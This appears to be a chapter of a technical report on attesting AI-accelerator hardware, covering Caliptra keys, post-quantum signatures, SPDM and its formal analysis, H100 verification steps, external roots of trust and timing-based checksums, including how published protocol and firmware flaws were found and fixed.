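Caliptra's IDevID certificate has an expiry date of 31 December 9999, so in practice it never expires. If a thief copies the key, verifiers will keep accepting it until someone revokes the certificate. CHIPS Alliance recommends that manufacturers run an online service where verifiers can check whether an IDevID certificate is still valid. NVIDIA runs one for the H100, and its verifier queries the service several times while checking the certificate chain. However, nobody will know to revoke the certificate unless someone notices the theft, and a careful thief can avoid detection.

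The owner of a Caliptra chip can reduce this risk by adding a secret that did not exist when the chip left the factory. Caliptra has two 16-byte slots of fuses for this purpose, and their contents help determine the LDevID:

1. When a new chip arrives, the owner instructs it to program one or both slots.
2. The chip restarts and derives a new LDevID from the UDS and the slots.
3. The chip certifies the new LDevID with its IDevID key.
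4. The owner checks the certificate and records the LDevID's public key.
5. From then on, the owner accepts only reports whose chain leads to the recorded key.

Someone who copied the UDS in the factory or during shipping cannot compute the new LDevID without the contents of the slots. Step 4 is still vulnerable, because this thief can also sign as the IDevID and could certify a false LDevID. The owner therefore needs other evidence that the LDevID came from the chip, such as a direct connection that nobody else can access. The method also fails if someone reads the fuses after the owner programs them, for example while the chip is away for repair.

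A large owner can also sign its own certificates for its chips. An unfinished draft from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, gives several reasons to do this. A data centre with parts from many manufacturers can check all of them against one root. The owner also needs to trust the manufacturer's signing system only on the day the owner issues its certificate. If criminals later steal the manufacturer's root key and use it to certify fake chips, the data centre's verifiers will reject those chips because they accept only the owner's root.

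To issue such a certificate safely, the issuer must know which chip holds the key. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard set of messages between hardware components, already has a command for obtaining a certificate request. Only the new key signs this request, so the request does not show which device it came from. The Open Compute Project proposes a second command, in which the device puts the request and the owner's nonce in an envelope and signs the envelope with an attestation key that already has a certificate.

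The owner must also choose which key to certify. A certificate for the LDevID remains usable after firmware updates, but one for a later key works only while the chip runs the firmware that produced that key. Certifying a later key can suit a tenant who rents a chip, because a change to the first mutable code or the owner's configuration would automatically stop the chip from using the tenant's certificate. The draft calls this deactivation and distinguishes it from revocation. If the operator reinstalls the old firmware, the old key returns and the certificate works again. A tenant who learns that the old firmware has a flaw must therefore also revoke the certificate.

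When a chip is sold, the new owner usually installs firmware signed with its own key. Caliptra mixes the owner's public key into the first mutable code's secret, so the alias keys change and the previous owner's certificates for them stop working. The LDevID stays the same unless the buyer programs an empty slot, and CHIPS Alliance does not expect second-hand buyers to find one. The seller should therefore remove the LDevID from its list of accepted keys, or the buyer's machine could still pass as part of the seller's fleet. Caliptra has no revocation service for LDevID certificates, so the seller must rely mainly on this list.

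### Signing without revealing which chip

A unique key helps a verifier exclude a stolen device, but it also works as a serial number. Two websites that verify the same laptop can compare public keys and learn that they share a visitor. For a data-centre GPU, the key could reveal that two supposedly separate services share a machine, or let outsiders estimate how many GPUs an operator has.

The simplest way to make the chips' reports indistinguishable would be to put the same private key in every chip. But an attacker who extracted the key from one chip could imitate them all, and nobody could revoke it without excluding the uncompromised chips. Early TPMs instead used an intermediary called a privacy certificate authority. The TPM generated a new signing key, proved its permanent identity to the authority, and received a certificate that did not reveal that identity. The authority had to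 take part each time a TPM needed a new key, and it could still identify the user if it cooperated with the verifier.

Direct anonymous attestation removes the intermediary from everyday use. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published the first scheme in 2004, and later versions became part of the TPM standard and Intel's processors. It has two steps:

1. In the join step, an issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs a credential for a secret number f that only the chip knows.
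2. In the sign step, the chip signs its report and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid credential without revealing the credential or f.

The verifier learns that some genuine chip signed the report, but not which one, so if a thief extracts f, the verifier has no serial number to block. The chip therefore takes a base number b and a large prime p, attaches the tag b^f mod p, and proves that the tag contains the same f as the credential. With toy numbers p = 23 and f = 6, the base 5 gives the tag 5^6 mod 23 = 8, and the base 7 gives 7^6 mod 23 = 4. If investigators find f = 6 in a stolen key, they publish it, and any verifier can compute the same tags and reject them. With real parameters, nobody can feasibly work out f from a tag.

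The choice of base controls how much privacy the user gets. If a verifier always uses the same base, each chip produces the same tag every time, so the verifier can recognize returning chips and limit how often each one connects. If the chip picks a new random base each time, even a single verifier cannot link its connections. The proofs are hard to design correctly, and researchers found flaws in the original scheme and in a later one that was meant to be faster. The H100's chain does not offer this anonymity, because its device identity certificate identifies a single GPU.

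### Signature algorithms and their replacements

Caliptra's original signature algorithm is ECDSA on P-384, a standard elliptic curve. A large quantum computer could break it by calculating the private key from the public key. The derivation of the secrets would remain secure because it uses only hashes, against which quantum computers have a much smaller advantage. So a chip can keep its UDS and use the derived secrets to generate key pairs for a different signature scheme.

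Caliptra 2.1 uses ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the main post-quantum signature standard. ML-DSA relies on a problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees many linear equations in some secret numbers, with a small random error in each equation, and has to find the numbers. Without the errors, the attacker could solve the equations with school algebra. ML-DSA arranges the equations in a repeating structure, a module lattice, to keep its keys reasonably small.

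Hash-based signatures need only a secure hash function. In the simplest version, the signer publishes the hashes of many secret numbers and signs a message by revealing some of the numbers, chosen according to the message. Each set of numbers is safe to use only once, because two signatures might reveal enough to forge a third. LMS, a standard scheme, combines many such sets under one public key and requires the signer to record which sets it has used. This suits a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year. It is riskier for a chip that signs reports frequently, since losing the record could cause it to use a set twice. SLH-DSA needs no record, but its signatures are much larger.

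| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Problem a forger must solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | Discrete logarithm on an elliptic curve |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Structured lattice problems |
| LMS (192-bit hash, up to 32,768 signatures) | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | Breaking the hash function |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | Breaking the hash function |

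A certificate contains at least one public key and one signature. In a chain of five certificates, the keys and signatures take up 960 bytes with ECDSA and about 36,000 bytes with ML-DSA-87. Chips have little room for certificates, and the Open Compute Project already lets them omit the intermediate certificates in an owner's chain from storage.

Research that Anthropic shared in November 2026 weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, one of which is ML-DSA. It produced a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that using it on the real standards would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The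 algorithm gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows, but ML-DSA keeps that dimension at 256 and becomes stronger by adding components. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to post-quantum algorithms. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise advises organizations already using ML-DSA to change nothing for now.

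The Cryptography Incident Review Group also recommends choosing the highest security level, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. Caliptra 2.1 does the first two, because it uses ML-DSA-87 and puts both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature on each certificate. The combination helps only if the verifier requires both signatures to be valid. If either is enough, a forger only has to break the weaker scheme.

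Replacing a signature scheme is much harder in a chip than in software. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, Microsoft, 2025) puts the whole subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 per cent of them in cryptographic accelerators and key storage. A firmware update can't add an accelerator. It could add a slower software version of ML-DSA to sign reports, but an older chip's ROM would still certify the first mutable code's key with ECDSA. Someone who could forge ECDSA signatures could forge that certificate and attach their own post-quantum key. The chip's owner could avoid this by certifying the new key directly with a post-quantum signature, but would have to do so before anyone could forge ECDSA signatures.

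Algorithms that looked promising have also failed late. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, but a chip designer who had built HAWK into ROM could not have removed it.

Buyers in late 2026 have little public information about which chips support post-quantum attestation. In October 2025, Bryankel announced Caliptra 2.1, which has hardware for ML-DSA, but did not name any chip that contained it. A Caliptra release does not mean that chips built with it are already on sale. Buyers can check a product by reading the algorithm named in each certificate, since a single ECDSA-only link makes the whole chain vulnerable to a quantum computer. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use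 quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for the wider federal government from 2035 to 2030.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies found them separately, and none is connected with Anthropic's lattice results. Both companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

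Three days earlier, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had endorsed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). That statement names no affected algorithm either. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. His advice on what to replace covers "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". This would include ECDSA, but it does not establish that anyone can forge an ECDSA signature.

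If someone found a practical way to calculate ECDSA private keys from public keys, new reports would immediately become untrustworthy. The attacker could take a GPU's public key from its attestation certificate, calculate the private key, and sign any measurements together with the verifier's fresh nonce. With the manufacturer's root private key, calculated the same way, the attacker could also certify GPUs that do not exist. Revoking certificates would not help if the revocation service signed its responses with the same algorithm.

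A break would also cast doubt on old reports. A company that checked a GPU in 2025 before sending it a model would still have made a sound decision, because a later break would not change what the GPU was running at the time. But a regulator who received the report from the company in 2028, after the break, could not tell whether the GPU had signed it in 2025 or someone had forged it the week before. The date of the break would be uncertain too, because others could have found the weakness earlier and kept it secret.

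Organizations that may need old reports as evidence can protect them in advance by adding a post-quantum signature and a date from an independent timestamping service, or by publishing a hash of each report in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. After the original signature scheme is broken, a forger could still produce a false report but could not give it a log entry from before the break.

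## How a verifier asks for a GPU's report and checks it

A chip with stored measurements and a certified signing key also needs an agreed way to send signed measurements to a verifier. NVIDIA's GPUs use SPDM, a standard from DMTF, an industry group whose members include NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Google. In SPDM, a requester sends requests and a responder answers them. When a customer checks a rented GPU, the requester is software in the customer's confidential virtual machine and the responder is the GPU.

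### The messages

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines several dozen messages, but a verifier needs only a few of them:

1. **Version.** The requester asks which versions of SPDM the device supports and picks the highest one that both sides share.
2. **Capabilities.** Each side lists the optional functions it supports, such as certificates or encryption.
3. **Algorithms.** The two sides settle on a hash function and a signature scheme.
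4. **Certificates.** The requester asks for hashes of the device's certificate chains. If it already has a chain with the same hash, it can skip the download.
5. **Challenge.** The requester sends a nonce, and the device signs it together with the conversation so far. This proves that the device holds the private key for its certificate.
6. **Measurements.** The requester sends another nonce, and the device returns signed measurements.
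7. **Session.** The two sides agree on secret keys and encrypt what follows.

Only the first three exchanges are required in every connection. Cremers, Dax and Naska note in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* that a requester can then start a session, skipping both the challenge and the measurements. An encrypted connection to a genuine GPU is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked its firmware.

OpenBMC, open firmware for the controllers that manage servers, has a function for step 6 that takes a 32-byte nonce, a list of the measurement records wanted, and the number of the slot that holds the signing key's certificate. SPDM also allows a requester to ask for measurements without a signature. Anyone on the path between the two sides could alter an unsigned reply, so a verifier has to require a signature.

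### Which bytes the signature covers

From SPDM 1.2 onwards, the device signs the byte string

L = N || Q || A

where N is the negotiation in steps 1 to 3, Q is the measurement request, and A is the reply up to the point where the signature begins. The verifier builds L from its own copies of the messages and checks the signature against that.

The server's operator might intercept a request for all the records and change it to a request for only record 1, which is sound. The device would then sign the changed request with its answer. The signature would not verify, because the verifier's L contains the original request. The same check protects the nonce, which is part of Q.

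N protects the negotiation. Without it, an attacker could delete the stronger algorithms from the requester's list and leave both sides with a weaker one. In SPDM 1.0 and 1.1, the measurement signature covers only Q and A, so the requester has to rely on the challenge signature to detect such a change. NVIDIA (2025) still uses SPDM 1.1 to collect measurements from its network devices. It lists only one hash function (SHA-384) and one elliptic curve (P-384) for them, so an attacker has no weaker option to force.

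L does not contain the certificate chain and does not need to, because the verifier would detect a substitute. If an attacker swapped in another genuine chip's certificates, the signature on L would fail to verify with that chip's public key. If the attacker made up a chain, its signatures would not lead back to the manufacturer.

### Agreeing on a session key

SPDM's usual method for step 7 is a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties compute a shared secret even if an eavesdropper reads every message. For example, with small numbers, both sides know the prime 23 and the base 5. The requester picks the secret number 6 and sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8. The device picks the secret number 15 and sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. The requester computes 19^6 mod 23, the device computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. With real parameters, nobody can feasibly work out the secret numbers from the values sent.

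Exchanging public values alone would not stop an attacker in the middle from running a separate exchange with each side. The device therefore signs the conversation, including both public values, with its certified key. By default, only the device proves its identity, but it can ask the requester to do the same.

On the H100, NVIDIA's driver opens the session with the GSP while the GPU starts up. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU's memory. They also recorded the driver's commands to the GSP and found that the contents were encrypted but most of the accompanying metadata was not. A malicious host could therefore watch which operations were in progress. It could also reorder, repeat or drop commands by altering the pointers that mark the next command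 in the queue, and a verifier could not detect either from a correct attestation report.

### How the H100 study worked

Gu and colleagues used a server with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs. They passed only one GPU to the confidential virtual machine because their system did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. Besides tracing the driver, they intercepted functions in nvTrust, NVIDIA's open-source verification software, to extract the certificates and reports. For the closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, they loaded modified libraries and inferred what CUDA was doing from the calls it made.

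The account of the checking procedure is well supported because it comes from code that the researchers could read and change. What happens inside the chip is less certain because its firmware is closed. The team's description of what the attestation key depends on changed between drafts. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) wrote that the key depends on measurements of security fuses. The 2026 paper describes it as depending on a fused secret and firmware measurements.

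The researchers also read the whole 16-megabyte block of host-addressable control registers, four bytes at a time. With confidential computing on, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero because a firewall hides most registers. However, 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what all of them do.

### Checking an H100, step by step

The verifier in this procedure runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine.

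1. It collects the GPU's five certificates.
2. It discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and puts its own local copy in that place.
3. It checks the signatures from the device identity certificate up to the root, and asks NVIDIA's online status service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. It requests the report, with a new nonce.
5. It checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
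6. It reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board, from a separate block of data in the report.
7. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference file for each of those two versions. It completes each file's certificate chain with another local root, then checks the chain and the signature.
8. It combines the two files into one list of allowed values and compares the report's 64 records with the list.
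9. If everything agrees, it reports success, and the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

Step 2 protects against a compromised driver that supplies a false root with a full set of false certificates beneath it. Every signature in that chain would be valid, but the false certificate directly below the root fails when the verifier checks it against the genuine root.

Steps 6 and 7 can accept an old release with a known vulnerability, because the verifier reads the version from the report and then fetches the reference file for that same version. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind an old file, which makes step 7 fail. Until NVIDIA does so, the only protection is for the customer to set a rule that rejects versions below a chosen minimum.

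The user makes the decision in the last step, and Gu and colleagues do not describe the GPU checking that verification took place. Careless software could presumably declare the GPU ready without looking at the report. Someone outside the machine, such as the owner of a model's weights, should therefore ask for the attestation result rather than rely on being told that the GPU is ready.

### One measurement record

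Each record contains a component's hash and fields for the measurement's format and size. The verifier uses the record's index, its number in the list, to determine which reference value to use.

Suppose record 9 contains a 48-byte hash, the length that SHA-384 produces. The verifier looks up index 9 in the two reference files. Exactly one of them should have an active entry there. If both do, the verifier treats the conflict as an error. The entry can allow more than one value, which lets NVIDIA accept several legitimate configurations of the same chip. The record passes if its hash equals any of the allowed values.

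If the hash differs, component 9 is not in an approved state, but the hash doesn't show how large the difference is, because a single changed bit and a complete replacement both produce an unrelated hash. Under the first version of its result format, NVIDIA's remote service could list the index of each mismatch with the reported and expected values. This helps engineers narrow down the fault if they know what the index stands for.

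### The fields of the verifier's token

The verifier sends its attestation result as a token, a small structured message. An overall part contains the issuer's name, a copy of the nonce and whether attestation succeeded. The detailed findings for each GPU are in a separate set, and the overall part contains a hash of that set. Before using the details, a relying party has to recompute the hash. Otherwise, someone could attach one GPU's good findings to another GPU's token.

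The current format, version 3, has 31 detailed fields. These are the most useful ones:

| Field | A good value means | A bad value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate status of the report | The chain is valid and no certificate in it has expired or been revoked | The chip is an imitation, or NVIDIA has withdrawn its certificate |
| Firmware identifier match | The attestation certificate and the report identify the same firmware | Someone combined a certificate and a report that do not belong together |
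| Report signature verified | The certified key signed exactly these bytes | Someone altered the report, or another key signed it |
| Nonce match | The GPU signed after this request | Someone replayed an old report |
| Reference files fetched | The verifier has the files for the reported driver and VBIOS | NVIDIA has no file for that version, or the service is out of reach |
| Reference file signatures verified | The files are the ones NVIDIA signed | Someone altered or forged a file |
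| Measurement result (`measres`) | The records match the allowed values | At least one component is in an unapproved state |
| Secure boot (`secboot`) | The GPU refuses unsigned firmware | That protection is off |
| Debug status (`dbgstat`) | Debugging is off | Someone may be able to read data inside the chip |

Version 2 gave a single true or false for the whole certificate check, so a customer who saw "false" could not tell whether a certificate had expired or NVIDIA had revoked it after a theft. Version 3 gives the expiry date, the status and the reason for any revocation. One possible reason is a hold, which in ordinary certificate practice is a suspension that the issuer can lift. NVIDIA's format has a separate warning for a hold, so that a customer can decide whether to keep using the GPU in the meantime.

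The token also contains the driver and VBIOS versions as text, which a relying party needs to enforce a minimum version.

### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

A customer can run the verifier inside the virtual machine or send the report to NVIDIA's remote service. Both options rely on NVIDIA's data, but they differ in what the relying party must trust to report the result accurately. An intruder in the virtual machine could make a local verifier skip the checks and report success, so the relying party needs separate evidence about the virtual machine, which the main processor can supply. With the remote service, an intruder in the virtual machine cannot forge a good result without NVIDIA's signing key. However, the relying party cannot inspect how the service works, whereas anyone can read the local verifier's source code. A relying party with its own secure computer can avoid both problems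 by having the report forwarded and running the checks there.

Checking a report locally still reveals some information to NVIDIA. The remote service receives the complete report, including every hash. A local verifier does not send the hashes, but it requests reference files by version and the revocation status of each certificate in the chain, including the one that identifies the individual GPU. NVIDIA could therefore learn which GPU a customer is about to use, when, and with which driver. Neither method sends the customer's model or data, which are not in the report.

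A remote verification service cannot issue new results during an outage. A local verifier cannot finish if the reference or revocation service is down, unless the customer has prepared for it. Reference files are easy to prepare because a saved copy has the same signature as a new one. Revocation checks are harder to prepare for because a saved answer cannot contain the nonce from a new inquiry.

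The customer must then either wait or go ahead without the revocation check. Going ahead is dangerous if the operator controls the network, because an operator with a revoked GPU can block the connection to NVIDIA and make it look like an outage. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a saved answer from an earlier revocation check for a short, fixed period. GPUs already marked ready can presumably keep working through an outage, since nothing in the procedure requires them to contact NVIDIA again. But a customer who demands a new attestation every hour would lose the use of them at the next check.

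### What the proofs about SPDM establish

SPDM resembles TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, but has more optional steps and more ways to repeat or restart them. Researchers analysed TLS 1.3 thoroughly while it was still being designed. DMTF's public documents on SPDM contained only a three-page discussion of threats.

Cremers and colleagues therefore translated SPDM 1.2 into rules for Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exists within the model. The work took six to seven person-months, partly because the specification describes the protocol in almost 200 pages of prose. Their main result for attestation can be written as

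Accept(V, D, x) at time i ⟹ Send(D, x) at some time t < i

The researchers proved that if a verifier accepts signed measurements under an honest device's public key, that device did send those measurements earlier. They also proved that the verifier can authenticate the device, that the two sides can authenticate each other if they choose to, and that an attacker does not learn the secret behind the session keys when the other party is honest. They could prove only in a simplified model that old session keys stay safe after a later theft.

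The proofs assume an attacker who can read, change, block and invent any message on the network, and who can get the certificate authority to certify a false key in an honest device's name. They also assume that the cryptography is perfect and that honest devices keep their private keys secret. The theorem does not require the measurement x to be true, so it gives no protection against measuring code that reports false values.

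DMTF recommends a successful challenge before the first measurement request. Cremers and colleagues found no need for it in their threat models, because the measurement signature was enough. They did find several weak points in the design:

- SPDM authenticates keys, not devices. A certificate may include the device's identifier but does not have to, so a verifier that needs to know which machine answered should require one.
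- Manufacturers can add their own messages with few restrictions. A badly designed one could reuse the protocol's secrets and undo its guarantees.
- Each side contributes only two bytes to a session's number, which gives 65,536 possibilities. In a mode where both sides already share a secret key, the device may also leave out its nonce. An attacker could then replay an old opening message until the device happened to repeat a number, and so bring back an old session key.

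### An attack across two modes

Tamarin could not handle the whole protocol at once, so the first study used four separate models, each covering one part. None of them could reveal an attack that combined parts. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) managed to build a single model with 71 rules. They expected to confirm the earlier results, but Tamarin found an attack.

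SPDM lets two parties start a session either with certificates or with a secret key that they already share. In certificate mode, the requester can stay anonymous. In shared-key mode, it proves its identity by showing that it knows the key. The attack mixes the two:

1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode. The device completes its part of the Diffie-Hellman exchange, and both sides compute the same session secrets.
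2. The attacker sends the closing message of shared-key mode instead of the one for certificate mode, and authenticates it with a key derived from those secrets.
3. The device checks the message with the key it has stored for the session. The check succeeds, because the attacker has the same key.
4. The device concludes that the requester knows the shared secret key, although the attacker has never seen it.

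The attack worked on releases of DMTF's reference software going back to 2021 and on a version in another programming language. DMTF recorded it as a critical vulnerability, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. A simple fix is for the device to remember the mode in which a session began and reject a closing message from the other mode. With this rule added, Tamarin proved the main properties for all the modes together in under three hours. DMTF changed both the standard and the software.

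The attack lets an outsider pose as a trusted requester, such as the management controller that is allowed to configure a device, but it does not let anyone forge a device's measurements. It works only on devices that support both modes. NVIDIA's list of commands for its network devices that use SPDM 1.1 includes none for opening a session, so the attack does not work on them.

Some problems remain after the repair. SPDM's developers told Cremers and colleagues that devices with little memory may store certificates between connections and check their validity only when storing them. Such a device could keep accepting a certificate after it expires.

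A proof about the protocol also does not rule out programming errors in a particular chip's firmware. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes one response, in which AdaCore and NVIDIA wrote part of SPDM 1.1 for NVIDIA's firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed so that tools can prove properties of the code itself.

### SPDM 1.4, Blackwell and AMD

SPDM 1.4, published in May 2025, added post-quantum signatures, including ML-DSA, and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on session keys. In ML-KEM, the requester sends a temporary public key, the device uses it to encrypt a new secret, and only the requester can recover that secret. The proofs by Cremers and colleagues cover SPDM 1.2 with Diffie-Hellman, so they do not automatically extend to ML-KEM. DMTF's reference software, *libspdm*, already follows version 1.4, but a chip gains the new algorithms only if its maker builds them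 in.

According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), the two sides cannot negotiate both an older signature, such as ECDSA, and a post-quantum one for the same connection. Some chips, such as those based on Caliptra 2.1, have both kinds on their certificates, but a verifier that wants measurements signed both ways would have to connect twice, once with each algorithm. A verifier that no longer trusts ECDSA should also refuse to fall back to it. The signature covers the negotiation, but an attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures could alter the negotiation and then sign the altered version.

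There is less evidence for GPUs after Hopper. NVIDIA's description of its token still lists Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and Hopper as passing the architecture check. However, Intel's sample result shows a pair of Blackwell GPUs passing the same kinds of check, so the description is probably out of date and the general procedure seems to have carried over. This does not establish that a Blackwell report also has 64 records or that its certificate chain has the same five links, because Gu and colleagues tested only the H100.

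AMD is a member of DMTF, and its server processors provided the confidential virtual machines in the H100 study, but neither fact shows that its AI accelerators can produce a signed report. A buyer would need to check whether AMD's documentation for the particular model describes the certificate chain, explains what each measurement means and gives a source of signed reference values.

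## How a second party measures the component again and signs its finding

A chip can send a correctly signed report with a matching hash while running altered firmware. CERT.hr's vulnerability notice *CVE-2026-11835* describes such a case in the ROM of Caliptra 2.1. When Caliptra updates its firmware in subsystem mode, the new image is held in memory outside Caliptra, and the ROM receives its address. The affected ROM does not check this address against the one the chip's designer set. An attacker who already controls the chip's main control unit can therefore supply a different address, let the ROM verify a genuine image there, and change the image before the ROM loads it. Caliptra then runs the altered firmware but reports the genuine image's hash. OSV's notice, also titled *CVE-2026-11835*, lists version 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one, so a buyer cannot tell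 from it whether a chip with that version is safe.

The verifier compares the device's own measurement with a reference value, but the device may report a false measurement, as in the Caliptra case, and the reference value may be the hash of harmful firmware. If one company makes the chip, writes the firmware and publishes the reference value, a match shows only that the chip reported a value on the company's own list. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) liken firmware that attests to itself to a compiler that hides its own backdoor, but they still expect such attestation to catch less sophisticated tampering.

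To check for a false m1, a second party obtains another measurement, m2, without relying on m1. It then signs a statement that identifies the device and the component and gives m2, the time and the method. Anyone who has both signed statements can compare them.

| Device's m1 | Second party's m2 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equals r | Equals r | The approved firmware is present, unless both measurements share a fault |
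| Equals r | Differs from r | The device misreports, or the firmware changed between the measurements |
| Differs from r | Equals r | The device loaded something other than what the second party read |
| Differs from r | Equals m1 | The device accurately reports unapproved firmware, or r is out of date |

The comparison works only if both parties hash the same bytes with the same function. If only one party includes the image's header, the hashes will differ even for identical firmware, and each measurement will need its own reference value.

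The second measurement also needs to have different causes of failure from the first. Suppose each misses 1 per cent of alterations. If the failures are independent, both miss an alteration once in 10,000 cases. But if one stolen key or one dishonest employee can defeat both, they may both miss it once in 100 cases.

### A separate chip that reads the firmware

Some NVIDIA boards have an external root of trust, a small security controller outside the component it protects. Gu and colleagues identify the H100's as Microchip's CEC1736. It comes first in the H100's boot order. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the*, the NVIDIA engineer adds that the controller controls the board's flash memory and manages updates to it. It also signs a report on itself and the flash contents, and sends it by a route outside the GPU's normal data connection. A flaw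 in the GPU's ROM could falsify the GPU's report without affecting the controller's.

NVIDIA documents the arrangement in more detail for the switch trays of its GB200 systems, which hold the chips that connect the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, a tray has five external roots of trust. One covers the management controller, one the main processor's start-up firmware, one a programmable chip, and one each of the two switch chips. Each returns 64 entries, which NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists. The most useful ones are:

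- the hash of the firmware that the component booted
- the hashes of the active and spare copies of that firmware in flash
- the hash of the firmware that the external root of trust itself is running
- the state of the fuses that block old firmware versions and withdrawn keys
- whether anyone has installed a debug token, and how many times

After an update, the component runs the new firmware while the external root of trust copies it over the old spare copy, which can take a few minutes. The reference values are based on the two copies being identical, so a verifier that checks before the copying finishes will get a false mismatch.

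The tray's management controller collects the reports and passes them on. It cannot alter them, because each external root of trust signs with its own key, but it can affect their freshness. The nonce is optional in the command for requesting a report, and the controller supplies one if the requester doesn't. A remote verifier should always send its own nonce, because otherwise a dishonest operator could replay an old report.

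These chips detect a replaced image in flash, but not firmware that arrives by another route, such as the GPU System Processor's main firmware, which the driver supplies on the H100. They also do not detect code that an intruder changes after it loads, or a processor that receives the right firmware but runs something else.

The signer also depends on the GPU's maker. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* states that every certificate for these chips leads to an NVIDIA root and that the company supports no other roots. Anyone who stole NVIDIA's root key could certify false keys for both the GPU and the external controller.

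Google and Microsoft have each put their own chip in this position. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) describes Google's Titan, which sits on the wires between the flash and the processor that boots from it. Every read of the start-up code passes through Titan, which can hold the whole board in reset. A TPM is not on this path, so the board can start without using it. Titan can also check regions of flash whose format it cannot parse, as long as it has the values they should contain. Google tried the design on main processors, management controllers and network cards. It had to run the flash connection more slowly than normal to give Titan time to act, which lengthened the boot and left network cards little margin to meet their start-up deadline.

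Microsoft's equivalent, Cerberus, likewise intercepts the host's accesses to flash. *Project Cerberus* describes a design in which each chip's certificate chains to a Microsoft root, and a manifest lists the firmware versions that Microsoft has authorized. An attestation service checks the measurements before a server may join the Azure cloud. When Microsoft announced the project, the draft covered motherboard firmware, and Microsoft hoped to add GPUs and other parts later.

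McCune and Altherr point out that an insider at one company could not defeat both Titan and a check built into the processor by its maker. This gives a cloud provider an independent check on its suppliers. For a tenant, however, the second signer is the cloud provider, which the tenant is not supposed to have to trust under confidential computing. The tenant still benefits if it can see both signatures, because a false result would then require the provider and the chip maker to cooperate or an attacker to compromise both. Microsoft says Cerberus's measurements go to Microsoft's own service, so a tenant would need Microsoft to release them.

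Standards could make it easier for other parties to supply the second chip. Open Compute Project's *OCP Security announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust* describes a design in which one root of trust checks the platform's firmware and receives reports from each peripheral's own root of trust. OpenPRoT, a project for open firmware on such platform chips, says that today's products often use custom interfaces, which make it costly for customers to change supplier. OpenPRoT firmware can also act as a verifier on the board.

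### A checksum with a time limit

A GPU without a second chip can still give evidence that does not depend on a key inside it. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for NVIDIA's A100 in which the GPU computes a checksum over the checking program's own code. The program is designed to leave no spare time, so an attacker who interferes with it either gets the wrong answer or returns the right one late.

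1. The verifier copies the program to the GPU and sends a random challenge to each of the 108 multiprocessors, the blocks of arithmetic units that do the GPU's work.
2. The program reads its own code from memory in an unpredictable order and mixes what it reads into a running checksum. The challenge determines the result, so nobody can calculate it in advance.
3. Each read takes about 250 to 500 clock cycles. The program fills the wait with more arithmetic, leaving no idle cycles for other code.
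4. The GPU adds up the checksums from all its threads and returns the total.
5. The verifier calculates the same checksum on the server's main processor and checks both the value and the time the GPU took.

An attacker could alter the program, keep a clean copy elsewhere in memory, and redirect each read of an altered location to the clean copy. The program reads in an unpredictable order, so the attacker has to check every read. The check adds at least one instruction to a loop that runs 100,000 times.

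Ivanov and colleagues ran the genuine program 100 times. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds

Adding a single instruction that does nothing raised the average time to 0.4977 seconds. The minimum was 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. About 0.5 per cent of honest runs would also exceed the limit, in which case the verifier repeats the test.

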